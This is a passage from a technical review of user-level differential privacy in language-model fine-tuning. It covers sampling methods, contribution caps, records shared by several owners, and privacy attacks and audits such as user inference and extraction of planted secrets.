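The consistent advantage of user-level sampling is more convincing than any single gap. When Chua and colleagues repeated the Enron comparison with a different recipe for private fine-tuning, user-level sampling did better at all three epsilons, by 0.23 to 0.32. It also did better on BookSum with larger versions of GPT-2. At an epsilon of 1, with the best cap for each method, its perplexity was 21.75 against 21.83 for the medium model and 19.19 against 19.28 for the large one. Moving from the small model to the large one lowered perplexity by about eight points, roughly ninety times as much as changing the method.

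BookSum may be a weak test of the two methods. Perplexity barely changes between an epsilon of 0.5 and one of 8, but falls by about three points when the noise is removed. With only 184 books to mask each book's contribution, neither method seems to learn much from the private text.

Without noise, the gap between the methods is wider. With ten records per unit, user-level sampling scored 18.64 on Enron and 24.12 on BookSum, compared with 19.53 and 25.62 for record-level sampling. Access to all of a person's text during training therefore helps, but at these epsilons the noise hides most of the benefit.

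User-level sampling slowed training only slightly. On GPT-2 large, a training step took 68 seconds, compared with 65 for record-level sampling and 63 for ordinary training. In the BookSum runs, user-level sampling was also less sensitive to the clipping threshold than record-level sampling, which makes it easier to tune.

The comparison by Charles and colleagues favours user-level sampling more clearly. On Stack Overflow, it did at least as well as record-level sampling at every epsilon and every budget, from 1,024 to 16,384 gradients per step. The advantage was largest at small epsilons and large budgets, as their noise calculations had predicted. On CC-News, user-level sampling did better in many settings but not all. Both methods beat the model without fine-tuning in every case.

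Large budgets favour user-level sampling partly because record-level sampling runs out of new text. At a cap of 16 and the largest budget, record-level sampling goes through its reduced set of CC-News articles at least 276 times in 2,000 steps. User-level sampling can draw on all 661,600 training articles for the same number of gradients.

The evidence on small epsilons is less settled for CC-News. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a Google Research summary of a later version of the study, reports that user-level sampling was better in most cases, except on CC-News under stricter privacy or with little computation. The 2024 paper agrees about computation, but it reports that user-level sampling did especially well on CC-News when epsilon was small. The later version may contain revised results. For now, the claim that stricter privacy favours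 merging rests mainly on Stack Overflow and on the noise calculations.

Charles and colleagues also checked whether the choice of method affects how well a model adapts to an individual user. They trained the finished models further on half of each test user's posts and tested them on the other half. Both models improved by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained.

### Why the theoretically better method did not help

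Asi and Liu's method drops outliers and adds less noise the more closely people's averaged gradients agree. In theory, it has the best possible error rate. Chua and colleagues tested whether gradients from real text agree closely enough for the method to help in practice.

Let τ be the distance within which most people's averages lie, and C the clipping threshold of plain user-level sampling. The noise in the Asi and Liu method is proportional to τ instead of C, but it carries an extra factor of

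√(8 · ln(e^ε · T/δ))

where T is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, this factor is about 13. The method also spends half of its epsilon on checking that the averages agree. It can therefore reduce the noise only if τ is a small fraction of C. Chua and colleagues calculated that for most settings the ratio has to be below 0.1. In both of their datasets it was about 1.

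For two gradients of length C, a distance of C corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a distance of 0.1C to about 6 degrees. The method therefore needs different people's average gradients to point in almost the same direction, and those of Enron senders do not. Using more records per person would bring the averages closer only slowly. Even if everyone's emails came from the same distribution, so that distances shrank in proportion to 1/√k for k records per person, reducing the distances tenfold would take 100 times as many records from each person. People also write about different things, and averaging more of their records does not remove that difference.

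### Users, batches and units behind the stated epsilons

Charles and colleagues considered the number of domains in CC-News too small for useful private training, so they calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many. The reported epsilons therefore don't apply to the real dataset, where a batch of a given size includes each domain with ten times the assumed probability. Releasing these models would give the domains a much weaker guarantee than the stated one.

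They examined this assumption by repeating the calculation for 7,417, 74,170 and 741,700 domains at an epsilon of 4. The training articles stayed the same, and only the noise changed. User-level sampling gained more from extra computation, while record-level sampling gained more from extra users. An insurer with a million customers and a modest computing budget might therefore lose little by choosing record-level sampling, which is also easier to set up. However, the simulation leaves out the benefit of the new text that more customers would bring.

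Chua and colleagues, like Charles and colleagues, shuffled their data but calculated epsilon as if they had used Poisson sampling, and argue that the comparison is still informative because the same mismatch affects both methods. It may not affect them equally, because shuffling guarantees that all ten of a person's capped records appear in every pass under record-level sampling, while the person appears only once per pass under user-level sampling. Neither study measured this difference. The stated epsilons also cover only the final training run, not the earlier runs used to choose learning rates and clipping thresholds.

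Only Stack Overflow and Enron have units that resemble people. A news domain may publish hundreds of journalists, so its articles are probably more varied than one person's writing. Averaging works better on varied records, so results on CC-News may overstate how well user-level sampling works for individual people. Enron has a different problem, which is that an email doesn't belong only to its sender and can reveal as much about its recipient. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies training on such shared records.

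### Experiments since 2024

Newer experiments apply user-level methods to other kinds of training but do not repeat the direct comparison. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) uses the Enron emails with GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights. It keeps only the sent-mail folders of 148 employees, which contain about 80,000 emails, or about 540 per person, compared with 13 per sender in the earlier study. The same collection can have 148 users or 18,000, depending on how researchers prepare it.

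Chen and colleagues used user-level sampling to find which public texts would best prepare the model for the emails. They set aside up to 30 per cent of the private data for this step and fine-tuned on the rest. At an epsilon of 1, perplexity was 16.78 with the chosen mixture and 19.88 with equal shares of all public sources. This 16 per cent reduction is more than twenty times the relative gap between record-level and user-level sampling on Enron. An organisation with a limited budget for experiments may gain more from choosing suitable public data than from changing how it samples people.

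Their results also varied between repeated runs of private training. At an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation of perplexity was 0.55 for the chosen mixture and 1.10 for equal shares. Their dataset has far fewer users than the one Chua and colleagues prepared, so its results probably vary more. Even so, differences of 0.2 between single runs look too small to rely on.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) applied merging to reinforcement learning at a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on math problems. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The method combines the gradients for all solutions to a problem and clips once, as user-level sampling does for a person's records, so the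 number of solutions has no effect on epsilon.

At an epsilon of 8, the model scored 2.65 percentage points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 3.24 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, than a control trained the same way without the reward signal. The private runs kept 85 to 90 per cent of the improvement from non-private training. Merging can therefore work on a model about twice the size of GPT-2 large, the largest model in the 2024 studies, although the experiment does not measure how much worse clipping each solution separately would have been.

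The privacy unit in that experiment is the problem, not the person who supplied it. If Ana supplied ten problems, the linear rule would give her an epsilon of 80. Bringing it back to 8 would take either more noise or a second level of merging across all of her problems.

*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes a compromise between the two sampling methods, used for SwiftKey, a phone keyboard. Some users contributed 20 sentences and others about 67,000. The developers sampled sentences with equal probability but allowed each user only once per batch. This lowered the loss and improved the keyboard's suggestions compared with their earlier way of sampling users.

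The limit stops any user from shifting a single step by more than C. But a user with 67,000 sentences will enter far more batches than one with 20, so their privacy loss accumulates faster. The calculation has to use the sampling rate of the most prolific user to give an epsilon that is valid for everyone.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) estimates how model size, computation and the amount of private data should grow together. Its training runs used each example at most once, but its estimates extend to much larger batches, which would require repeating examples from a real dataset. The study therefore suggests reading its results as user-level privacy with a fixed number of users who each supply unlimited text. This assumption is more realistic for prolific writers than for customers with ten messages each.

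Developers producing synthetic text choose between the two sampling methods when they fine-tune the model that will generate it. Ponomareva and colleagues regard private fine-tuning as the best way to produce such text when data and computation are sufficient. The generated text has the same privacy guarantee as the model, so a customer's epsilon depends on the sampling method used in training. Neither 2024 study tested whether a small improvement in perplexity makes the text more useful.

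*SynBench* (2025) compared private text generators with 1 to 8 billion weights and found that quality fell as the private data became less like the pre-training text. It also warns that results can look too good if the pre-training text already included the supposedly private data, and that the stated epsilon does not cover that earlier exposure. Public collections such as the Enron emails carry this risk, so the filtering by Charles and colleagues makes their results easier to trust.

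Many experiments still use the document as the unit of privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) does this when fine-tuning models on Wikipedia-based text, on the grounds that it represents settings where each document belongs to a different person. For an insurer whose customers write repeatedly, such an experiment would overestimate the accuracy possible with user-level privacy at the same epsilon.

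## Studies of which records to keep, including documents shared by several people

A low contribution cap discards messages and favours customers who write little, while a high cap requires more noise. The best choice depends on epsilon, on how unevenly people contribute and on what the insurer wants to compute.

### The best cap for a count

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, worked out this trade-off for a sum. Suppose customer i wrote xᵢ messages and the insurer wants to publish the total. It counts at most k messages per customer and adds Laplace noise of scale k/ε. The average error is then at most

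k/ε + Σᵢ max(0, xᵢ − k)

The first term is the average size of the noise, and the second is the number of messages above the cap. The true average error is at least half of this figure.

Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one message from every customer over the cap. This is worthwhile as long as more than 1/ε customers are over it. The best cap is therefore the number of messages from the customer ranked ⌈1/ε⌉ when customers are ordered from most messages to fewest.

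In this example, 1,000 customers wrote 1,730 messages in total. Of these customers, 900 wrote one message each, 90 wrote five each, nine wrote 20 each and one wrote 200. The last three columns give the bound on the average error.

| Cap | Messages lost | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 730.5 | 732 | 750 |
| 5 | 330 | 332.5 | 340 | 430 |
| 20 | 180 | 190 | 220 | 580 |
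| 200 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |

The best cap falls from 200 to 20 to 5 as epsilon gets smaller. At an epsilon of 0.5, the best cap is 20, the second-highest contribution. It would still be 20 if the busiest customer had written 20,000 messages, although the count would then miss nearly all of that customer's messages.

Amin and colleagues tested the rule by estimating the total number of ratings in MovieLens, a collection of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. They compared it with caps at the median and the 95th percentile of ratings per person. Each fixed percentile worked well only near one value of epsilon. By their formula, the 95th percentile is the right cap at an epsilon of about 0.00014. At the much larger epsilons that organisations normally use, a simple count over this many people should cap almost nobody.

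As with a cap at the median, the insurer has to estimate the best cap privately or rely on what it already knows about similar data.

### Bias in a trained model

Amin and colleagues also analysed training on capped data. Compared with the best available model, the trained model can do worse because the sample is finite, because of the privacy noise, or because capping has changed the mix of records. If n records shrink to n_k after capping, the error from the changed mix is at most the smaller of

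2 · √(½ · ln(n/n_k)) and 2 · √(2 · (n/n_k) · V)

Here V measures how much a model's error varies from person to person. If everyone's messages are statistically alike, V is zero and capping causes no bias, however many messages it removes. If people differ, the bias depends on how much of the data the cap keeps. In the example, a cap of 20 keeps 1,550 of the 1,730 messages. The first formula then gives 0.47, which is too loose to help the insurer set a cap, since the error can only range from 0 to 1.

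Capping could do more harm if prolific people also supply better records, a possibility that Ponomareva and colleagues raise in their guide.

Collecting more data does not always reduce the error. Suppose one business customer always sends a tenth of all messages. If the cap rises in step with the dataset, that customer's share stays the same, and so does the noise relative to the total. If the cap stays fixed, the customer becomes increasingly under-represented. Amin and colleagues call the remaining error the "cost of privacy" and suspect that it is unavoidable in general, but leave the question open. In their simulations with very uneven contributions and an epsilon of 1, the best cap affected only two to eight people, yet the bound on the error stayed well above zero.

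This argument depends on the same people keeping the same shares as the data grows. If an insurer's data grows because it gains customers, each person's share shrinks and a higher cap becomes practical, as with the diabetes count.

### Moving values instead of dropping records

When computing an average, the insurer can limit a prolific customer's influence without discarding any records. In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) looked for the method with the smallest worst-case error over all possible datasets. They did not assume, as much earlier work did, that a person's records are independent draws from one distribution.

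Suppose every record is a value between 0 and U. The program ranks people from most records to fewest and sets T to U times the number of records held by the person at rank 2/ε. For someone with m records, it moves each value into an interval of width T/m centred on U/2. People whose total cannot exceed T keep their values unchanged.

In the earlier example, suppose each message has a satisfaction score from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 1. The second-highest contributor has 20 messages, so T is 20. The program moves all 200 of the busiest customer's scores into the range 0.45 to 0.55 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The noise is then the same as with a cap of 20.

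The worst-case error of the published average is 0.064. It would be 0.116 with no limit, or if the program replaced 180 of the busiest customer's scores with zero. The error is smaller because the method uses the middle of the range, and a replacement score of 0.5 can be wrong by at most half a point. Setting those 180 scores to 0.5 and keeping the other 20 unchanged would do equally well. The drawback is that the method pulls the busiest customer's contribution towards 0.5. If that customer always gives a score of 0.9, the method lowers the overall average by 0.04.

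Rameshwar and Tandon tested the method on simulated bus speeds of up to 65 km/h. Its average error was much smaller than that of the rule by Amin and colleagues, which did slightly worse than adding noise without a cap. The test favours the new method in two ways, though. The new method treats the number of records per person as public, while the older rule uses half of its epsilon to estimate a threshold. The simulated speeds were also centred on the middle of the range, where moving values towards the middle adds little error.

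Their formula may also explain why training needs lower caps than counting. When the program publishes d numbers instead of one, the rank becomes 2d/ε, because every number needs its own noise. In the example, publishing 100 numbers at an epsilon of 1 would lower T from 20 to 1, which restricts everyone with more than one message. Training adds noise to far more numbers, since a gradient has millions of entries. The formula does not apply directly to DP-SGD, which uses Gaussian noise, but it fits the finding by Charles and colleagues that a cap near the median worked well for language models.

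### Smaller shares for people with more records

A single cap can overprotect people who are below it. Suppose the insurer promises everyone an epsilon of 8, caps each person at ten messages and divides epsilon equally, so that each message gets 0.8. Ana has ten messages and a total epsilon of 8, but Ben has only one message and an epsilon of 0.8, so the model learns less from him than the promise allows.

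Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues, in *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, divide each person's epsilon by their number of records, so each of Ana's messages gets 0.8 and Ben's one message gets 8. They do this either by including records in batches less often for people with more records, or by sampling all records at the same rate but clipping gradients more tightly for those people. With the second method, the limit on Ana's gradients is about a tenth of the limit on Ben's.

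Both versions keep all of Ana's text. Like user-level sampling, they give her ten messages together about as much weight as Ben's one. The insurer gets more varied text, but the bias towards people who write little remains.

Kaiser and colleagues trained an image classifier on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, who have between 1 and 92 images each. At a user-level epsilon of 8, both versions did about as well as ordinary record-level training, which protects patients with many images much less. Dividing epsilon equally under a single cap gave worse results as the cap rose. With individual shares, the results hardly changed between a cap of one, where all these methods train on a single image per patient, and a cap of 64, so the extra images neither hurt nor helped much.

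The method treats the number of records per person as public. Kaiser and colleagues consider this acceptable in most cases, but a patient with 92 X-rays is probably seriously ill, so the number itself can be sensitive. They also describe a version that keeps the number private by removing a patient's images from training once the patient's epsilon is used up. They did not pursue it, because models often forget data that drops out partway through training.

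Their accounting uses the general group privacy lemma, which is loose for DP-SGD, so calculating the privacy guarantee directly would probably allow less noise. They have not yet compared the method with user-level sampling, which limits each person's influence without making record counts public.

### Separate limits for records and people

Some messages need more protection than others, and some customers may ask for more. Ding and colleagues define a guarantee, Hybrid-PDP, that gives each record r its own limit, Φ_rec(r), and each person u another, Φ_user(u). Removing record r may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(Φ_rec(r)), and removing any or all of person u's records may change it by a factor of at most e^(Φ_user(u)).

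If a single epsilon applied to everyone, meeting the user-level limit would also meet the record-level limit. When people and records have individual limits, meeting one kind doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Suppose Ana's personal limit is 1, her message about a new diagnosis has a limit of 0.1, and her other nine messages have limits of 0.3 each. A user-level epsilon of 1 would not protect the diagnosis enough, and using every record's limit in full would add up to 2.8, which exceeds her personal limit.

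The simplest solution is to apply the strictest limit that could ever occur to every record. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, this would mean an epsilon of about 0.000000015, and the resulting errors were 100 per cent or more. Their method instead picks a threshold τ that suits the data:

1. It removes every record whose limit is below τ, and treats the remaining records as if their limit were exactly τ.
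2. For each person, it keeps as many of these records as fit within the personal limit, which is Φ_user(u)/τ rounded down.
3. It runs an ordinary record-level method on what is left.

With τ at 0.2, the program removes Ana's message about the diagnosis and keeps five of the other nine. It could keep up to 15 messages from a customer with a personal limit of 3, so the contribution cap differs from person to person.

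The final query runs at an epsilon of only τ/4. Choosing τ privately uses half of the privacy allowance. The program also has to halve epsilon because removing one of Ana's messages can make room for another, so two records may change at once.

To choose the threshold τ, the program tries a series of values, each double the one before. It scores each value by the number of records kept, minus a penalty that grows as τ shrinks, and adds noise to the scores. In one test, setting τ to twice the best value raised the error more than 500-fold.

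Ding and colleagues tested counts, sums and maximums on nine datasets, including payrolls, bank transactions and online sales. Their method had the smallest error in 26 of 27 cases. Its error was 16.56 times smaller on average than that of the best alternative in each case, and the median was 6.61 times smaller. The exception was a count of Czech bank transactions, where its error was 16 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for an older method.

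The limits in these tests were simulated in a way that may make the results for sums look better than they should. Ding and colleagues suggest that a large cash deposit might need more protection than the purchase of a cup of coffee, but in four of the datasets, larger amounts tended to get weaker protection. The program removes the most strictly protected records first, so in those datasets it mostly removed small amounts, which barely affect a sum. An insurer counting messages about diabetes could lose many of them if those messages had the strictest limits.

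The method's guarantee has no delta, so it does not yet extend to DP-SGD. Ding and colleagues leave a version with a delta to future work. The method also assumes that each record belongs to one person.

### Emails that belong to several people

The Enron experiments assigned each email to its sender alone. If Alice emails Bob to ask how he is recovering from surgery, the privacy guarantee covers that message as part of Alice's data but not Bob's. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh and colleagues therefore assign each email to its sender and all its recipients.

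The usual form of user-level sampling fails when people share documents, because an email from Alice to Bob affects the averaged gradients of both. Changing all of Alice's emails could change her own average and that of everyone she corresponds with. If she has 50 correspondents, 51 clipped averages may change instead of one.

Ganesh and colleagues define a guarantee for this situation called fixed-graph privacy. Each record i has a text xᵢ and a set of owners eᵢ. Two datasets are neighbours if each record has the same owners in both and the texts differ only in records owned by one person u. Those texts may differ completely. Under this guarantee, the trained model would be nearly the same even if someone had replaced the text of every email Alice sent or received.

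Fixed-graph privacy protects what people wrote but not who wrote to whom. If an employee exchanged 40 emails with a cancer clinic, it would protect the contents of the emails but would not formally hide that the exchange took place. Ganesh and colleagues advise keeping the lists of owners confidential.

Node privacy is a stronger guarantee that also hides whether a person is in the data. Its neighbouring datasets differ by one person and every email that person sent or received.

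### Choosing among five emails

To get fixed-graph privacy, Ganesh and colleagues first select a set of emails in which nobody owns more than k. They then train with record-level sampling and calculate epsilon for k records, as they would if each email had one owner. They illustrate the selection with five emails and a cap of two:

| Email | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob |
| 2 | Alice | Bob and Carol |
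| 3 | Bob | Dave |
| 4 | Carol | Bob |
| 5 | Dave | Carol |

Their greedy method sorts the emails by number of owners, fewest first, then goes through the list once and keeps each email unless one of its owners has already reached the cap. Email 2 comes last because it has three owners and the others have two each. If the method breaks ties by email number, it keeps emails 1 and 3, which brings Bob to the cap. It then skips email 4 because Bob owns it, keeps email 5, and skips email 2 because Bob owns that too.

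The result is three emails, the most possible, because Bob owns four of the five and the program can keep only two of those. Emails 1, 4 and 5 would also satisfy the cap.

Finding the largest possible selection is trivial when each record has only one owner, because each person's records can be chosen separately. The problem becomes NP-hard when records are shared, even at a cap of one record per person, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

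Selecting which emails to keep does not increase epsilon under fixed-graph privacy as long as the selection depends only on who owns each email. Choosing the longest emails, as Chua and colleagues did in one of their tests, would break this condition, because a change in the length of one of Alice's emails could affect which emails between other people are kept.

The same kind of chain reaction makes node privacy difficult. If Alice and her two emails are removed from the example, the greedy method keeps emails 3, 4 and 5. Email 4, from Carol to Bob, is in the training data only because Alice is absent. In a large network, one person's removal could change whether many emails between other people are kept.

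Existing node-private methods are too slow for training. Even counting emails with them requires solving an optimisation problem with one variable per email, and training would require a similar calculation for every model weight at every step. Ganesh and colleagues think realistic attacks that exploit the difference between the two guarantees are unlikely, but they leave the question open.

### Tests on scientific abstracts

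Ganesh and colleagues tested the selection on 1.9 million abstracts of scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as its owners. They fine-tuned a very small language model to predict missing words, with epsilon values from 4 to 64.

When documents have several owners, a cap on the number kept per person can exclude most of them. At a cap of two, the greedy method kept 370,019 abstracts, about a fifth of the total, and at a cap of three it kept 475,831. In simulated networks where a few people owned many records, the selected set was only 32 to 60 per cent as large as in networks with more even ownership.

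A slower exact method found a maximum of 374,663 and 482,128 abstracts, and the greedy method reached nearly 99 per cent of that. The shortfall raised the necessary noise by at most 1.25 per cent and the model's loss by at most 0.25 per cent, so a better search would hardly help.

The program can also go through the list again and add second copies of abstracts whose authors are still below the cap, with each copy counting towards the cap. At a cap of three, this increased the selection to 651,409 records, and the larger dataset needed less noise. For the abstracts, allowing copies gave better models at every epsilon and cap tested. In a simulated classification task, copies helped only at epsilons up to about 1 or 2, where noise was most harmful.

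When copies were allowed, the exact method produced a larger selection but a worse model. At a cap of three, it chose 692,943 records but only 231,429 different abstracts, using nearly every one three times, often because a paper with a single author counts toward only one person's cap. The greedy method tries every abstract once before repeating any, which preserves more variety.

The greedy method also favours papers with few authors. To measure the effect of this bias, Ganesh and colleagues trained with the same noise on a random selection of the same size that ignored the cap. The random selection gave a clearly better model. The difference was at least as large as the effect of dividing epsilon by about 1.4. Abstracts with more authors than the median were at least as useful for training as a random mix.

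They then tried to reduce the bias by alternating between papers with few authors and papers with many. This produced smaller selections, which needed more noise. For the abstracts, it didn't help at any epsilon tested, and the largest selection was always the best. But in the simulated task, a moderate correction improved accuracy.

For email, the same preference would remove announcements with many recipients first and keep one-to-one messages. This could help a model by removing repetitive text, or hurt it by leaving out group discussions. The abstracts do not show which effect is larger.

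Ganesh and colleagues also compared DP-SGD with a variant that correlates the noise between steps, so that later noise cancels some of the earlier noise. For this variant, the program must space out each person's records across batches. DP-SGD did better on the abstracts at every epsilon. The variant sometimes did better on the simulated task, mainly when epsilon was large, ownership was uneven or people had many records.

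As in the CC-News experiments, the stated epsilons do not apply to the models actually trained. Ganesh and colleagues calculated the noise as if each batch held at least 131,072 abstracts, but the real batches held at most 65,536.

### Selecting records in parallel

The greedy method has to process records one at a time because each decision depends on the earlier ones, so it is slow for very large collections. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that many computers can run together.

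The program first puts all records in one random order. In each round, every person below the cap proposes their highest-ranked available records, up to the number they have room for. The program keeps a record only if all its owners propose it. It then removes the remaining records of anyone who has reached the cap and starts the next round. Each round keeps at least one record, because all owners of the highest-ranked available record propose it.

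Suppose the order in the five-email example is 1 to 5. In the first round, Alice and Bob both propose emails 1 and 2, Carol proposes 2 and 4, and Dave proposes 3 and 5. The program keeps emails 1 and 2 because all their owners agree. Alice and Bob have now reached the cap, which rules out emails 3 and 4. In the second round, Carol and Dave both propose email 5, and the program keeps it too.

A different order can keep fewer emails. If emails 2 and 4 rank highest, the program keeps both in the first round. Bob and Carol have then reached the cap, and every other email belongs to at least one of them, so the selection ends with two emails instead of three.

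Unlike the greedy method, the random order is not designed to favour emails with few recipients. But some of the same bias probably remains, because an email with 30 recipients still needs 31 people to propose it in the same round.

Ponomareva and colleagues say the method can handle datasets too large for a single machine. Cohen-Addad and colleagues report no experiments, so the method's running time and how many records it keeps compared with the greedy method are still unknown.

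## Attacks and audits: does more data per person leak more in practice?

People who contribute more records are easier to detect in a trained model, and the effect can be large when training adds no noise. Under record-level privacy, attacks have found much less leakage than the linear rule permits, even for people with hundreds of records. But an attack measures only the minimum leakage, so the true privacy loss could be anywhere between the measured figure and the linear bound.

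### Looking for a record or looking for a person

In membership inference, an attacker who has the exact text of a record tries to tell whether a model trained on it. The attacker usually relies on models giving a higher probability to texts they have trained on. In user inference, the attacker tries to tell whether the training data included anything by a particular person, and needs only other samples of that person's writing. If the insurer trained a model solely on messages from customers with diabetes, someone with a few of Ana's letters could use them to learn that she has diabetes.

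Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, were the first to test user inference on large language models. For each of m texts by the target, their attack compares the probability under the fine-tuned model with the probability under a reference model that has not seen the person's data, and averages the results:

T = (1/m) · Σᵢ ln(p_tuned(xᵢ) / p_reference(xᵢ))

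The reference model corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict. A high T suggests that the person's writing was in the training data.

They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a public model with 125 million weights, on texts from some of the people in each dataset and kept the others as a comparison group. They also set aside a tenth of each person's texts for the attacker. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen person from the training data higher than a randomly chosen outsider, which is 50 per cent for random guessing.

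| Dataset | People or web domains | Fewest texts each | Median texts each | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 | 28 | 279 | 88% |
| CC-News | 2,839 | 30 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 100 | 144 | 56% |

The median Reddit user has more texts than the median news domain but is harder to detect. Kandpal and colleagues explain this partly by each person's share of the data. In a simplified model, they prove that the average score is at most the person's share times a measure of how unusual their writing is. This bound is the same whether Ana wrote 10 of 10,000 messages or 100 of 100,000. The rough formula for DP-SGD behaves similarly when the batch size and number of steps are fixed.

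To isolate the effect of the number of texts, the researchers created artificial users by inserting the same ten-token phrase into every text of a real user. On CC-News, AUROC was 77 per cent for artificial users with 100 articles each and close to chance for those with five. Repeating a phrase of only five tokens across a user's texts raised AUROC on CC-News from 63 to 69 per cent, so an email signature could make Ana noticeably easier to detect.

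Every real user in these tests had at least 28 texts, so the headline figures may overstate the risk to a customer with ten messages. But the attack reached an AUROC of 73 per cent on Enron even when the attacker had only one email from each person.

### Which defences helped

Clipping gradients without adding noise had no effect on user inference. Stopping training early helped little, because on CC-News the attack reached 95 per cent of its final AUROC after 5 per cent of training. Removing exact duplicates within each news domain lowered the attack's AUROC from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent. Limiting the number of texts per person worked well, but Kandpal and colleagues consider it practical only when there are many people.

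Record-level privacy also helped. On the Enron emails, AUROC fell from 88.1 per cent without noise to 67.9 per cent at an epsilon of 32 and 64.7 per cent at an epsilon of 2. But the private models had learned less. At an epsilon of 32, the model's loss was 2.67, which ordinary training reached a third of the way through its first pass. Some of the protection may therefore come from poorer learning in general.

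AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide what happens when an attacker flags only the few people with the highest scores. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack identified 8.8 per cent of the people in the training data with an epsilon of 2, compared with 4.4 per cent without noise. These percentages correspond to six and three people out of 68, so the apparent increase could easily be due to chance.

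### Repeating one secret

Extraction is more damaging than detection, because the attacker recovers the private text itself. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the model the words that came before each secret and checked whether it produced the rest. Without private fine-tuning, the success rates were:

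| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

In each model, extraction stays rare up to some number of copies and then rises steeply. If an account number appears in ten of Ana's messages, the risk could be negligible or close to 90 per cent, depending on the model. The secrets in this test varied with the number of copies, so Noor and colleagues repeated it on Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at every number of copies. The success rate rose from zero with one copy to 90 per cent with ten.

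With DP-SGD at a record-level epsilon of 5, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts across the four models succeeded, even with 50 copies of a secret. Drawing ten random answers for each secret did not help either. Clipping without noise delayed extraction on Llama and Gemma 2, but on Gemma 3 it raised the extraction rate at 50 copies from 62 to 83 per cent.

The private models in this comparison were much less accurate. On a test with three possible answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent, and VaultGemma's fell from 54 to 32 per cent, which is about the level of guessing. But poor learning does not explain the whole result. In separate runs with settings tuned for each model, Gemma 2 was 79 per cent accurate at an epsilon of 5, compared with 87 per cent without privacy, and still revealed none of the secrets.

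### Turning detection rates into an epsilon

An audit tests a privacy claim with an attack. Ponomareva and colleagues consider audits necessary before anyone shares private synthetic data. To test a guarantee for people with up to ten records, an auditor can invent a customer with ten copies of one text. The copies' gradients point the same way, which is close to the worst case in the proofs. If the insurer uses user-level sampling, all ten copies need the same customer identifier, or the program will treat them as ten people.

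The auditor then measures how often the attack correctly reports a planted text (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it reports a text that was never in the data (the false positive rate, FPR). If S is the set of outputs for which the attack answers "present", the definition of differential privacy gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Swapping the two datasets in this argument gives a second bound, and the auditor uses the larger of the two. To allow for chance, *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) puts a lower confidence limit in the numerator and an upper one in the denominator.

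Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) report rates for a worked example in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They planted 3,000 artificial emails in the Enron data, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on it without differential privacy, and had the model write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model only on the synthetic emails and checked whether it favoured the planted emails over 3,000 similar ones they had left out.

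With ten copies of each planted email, the strongest test found 32.7 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Delta is negligible, so the estimate of epsilon is ln(0.327/0.01), or about 3.5. With 95 per cent confidence limits, the true positive rate is at least 31.0 per cent and the false positive rate at most 1.42 per cent, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 3.1. With three copies, the attack found only 2.4 per cent of the emails, for an estimate of 0.9 and a lower bound of about 0.3. These bounds are approximate because the confidence limits treat the planted emails as independent trials, although they all shared one training run.

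If a program were claimed to have a user-level epsilon of 1 for people with ten records, a lower bound of 3.1 would show that the claim was false. The same bound would be consistent with a claim of 8 but would not prove it correct.

Audits of this kind cannot test very large epsilons. With 3,000 planted texts and 3,000 controls, even a perfect attack would give a lower bound on epsilon of only about 6.7. Confirming an epsilon of 50 this way would take roughly 10²² trials. Experiments therefore cannot directly check most of the large values that the linear rule produces for prolific writers.

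Mitchell and colleagues also express leakage as μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. For the same planted emails, μ rose from 0.36 with three copies to 2.50 with ten, almost sevenfold for about three times as many copies. For six of the seven kinds of text tested at both levels, μ grew faster than the number of copies. This is consistent with the proofs because they limit the worst case, and one text's measured leakage can start far below that limit and approach it quickly.

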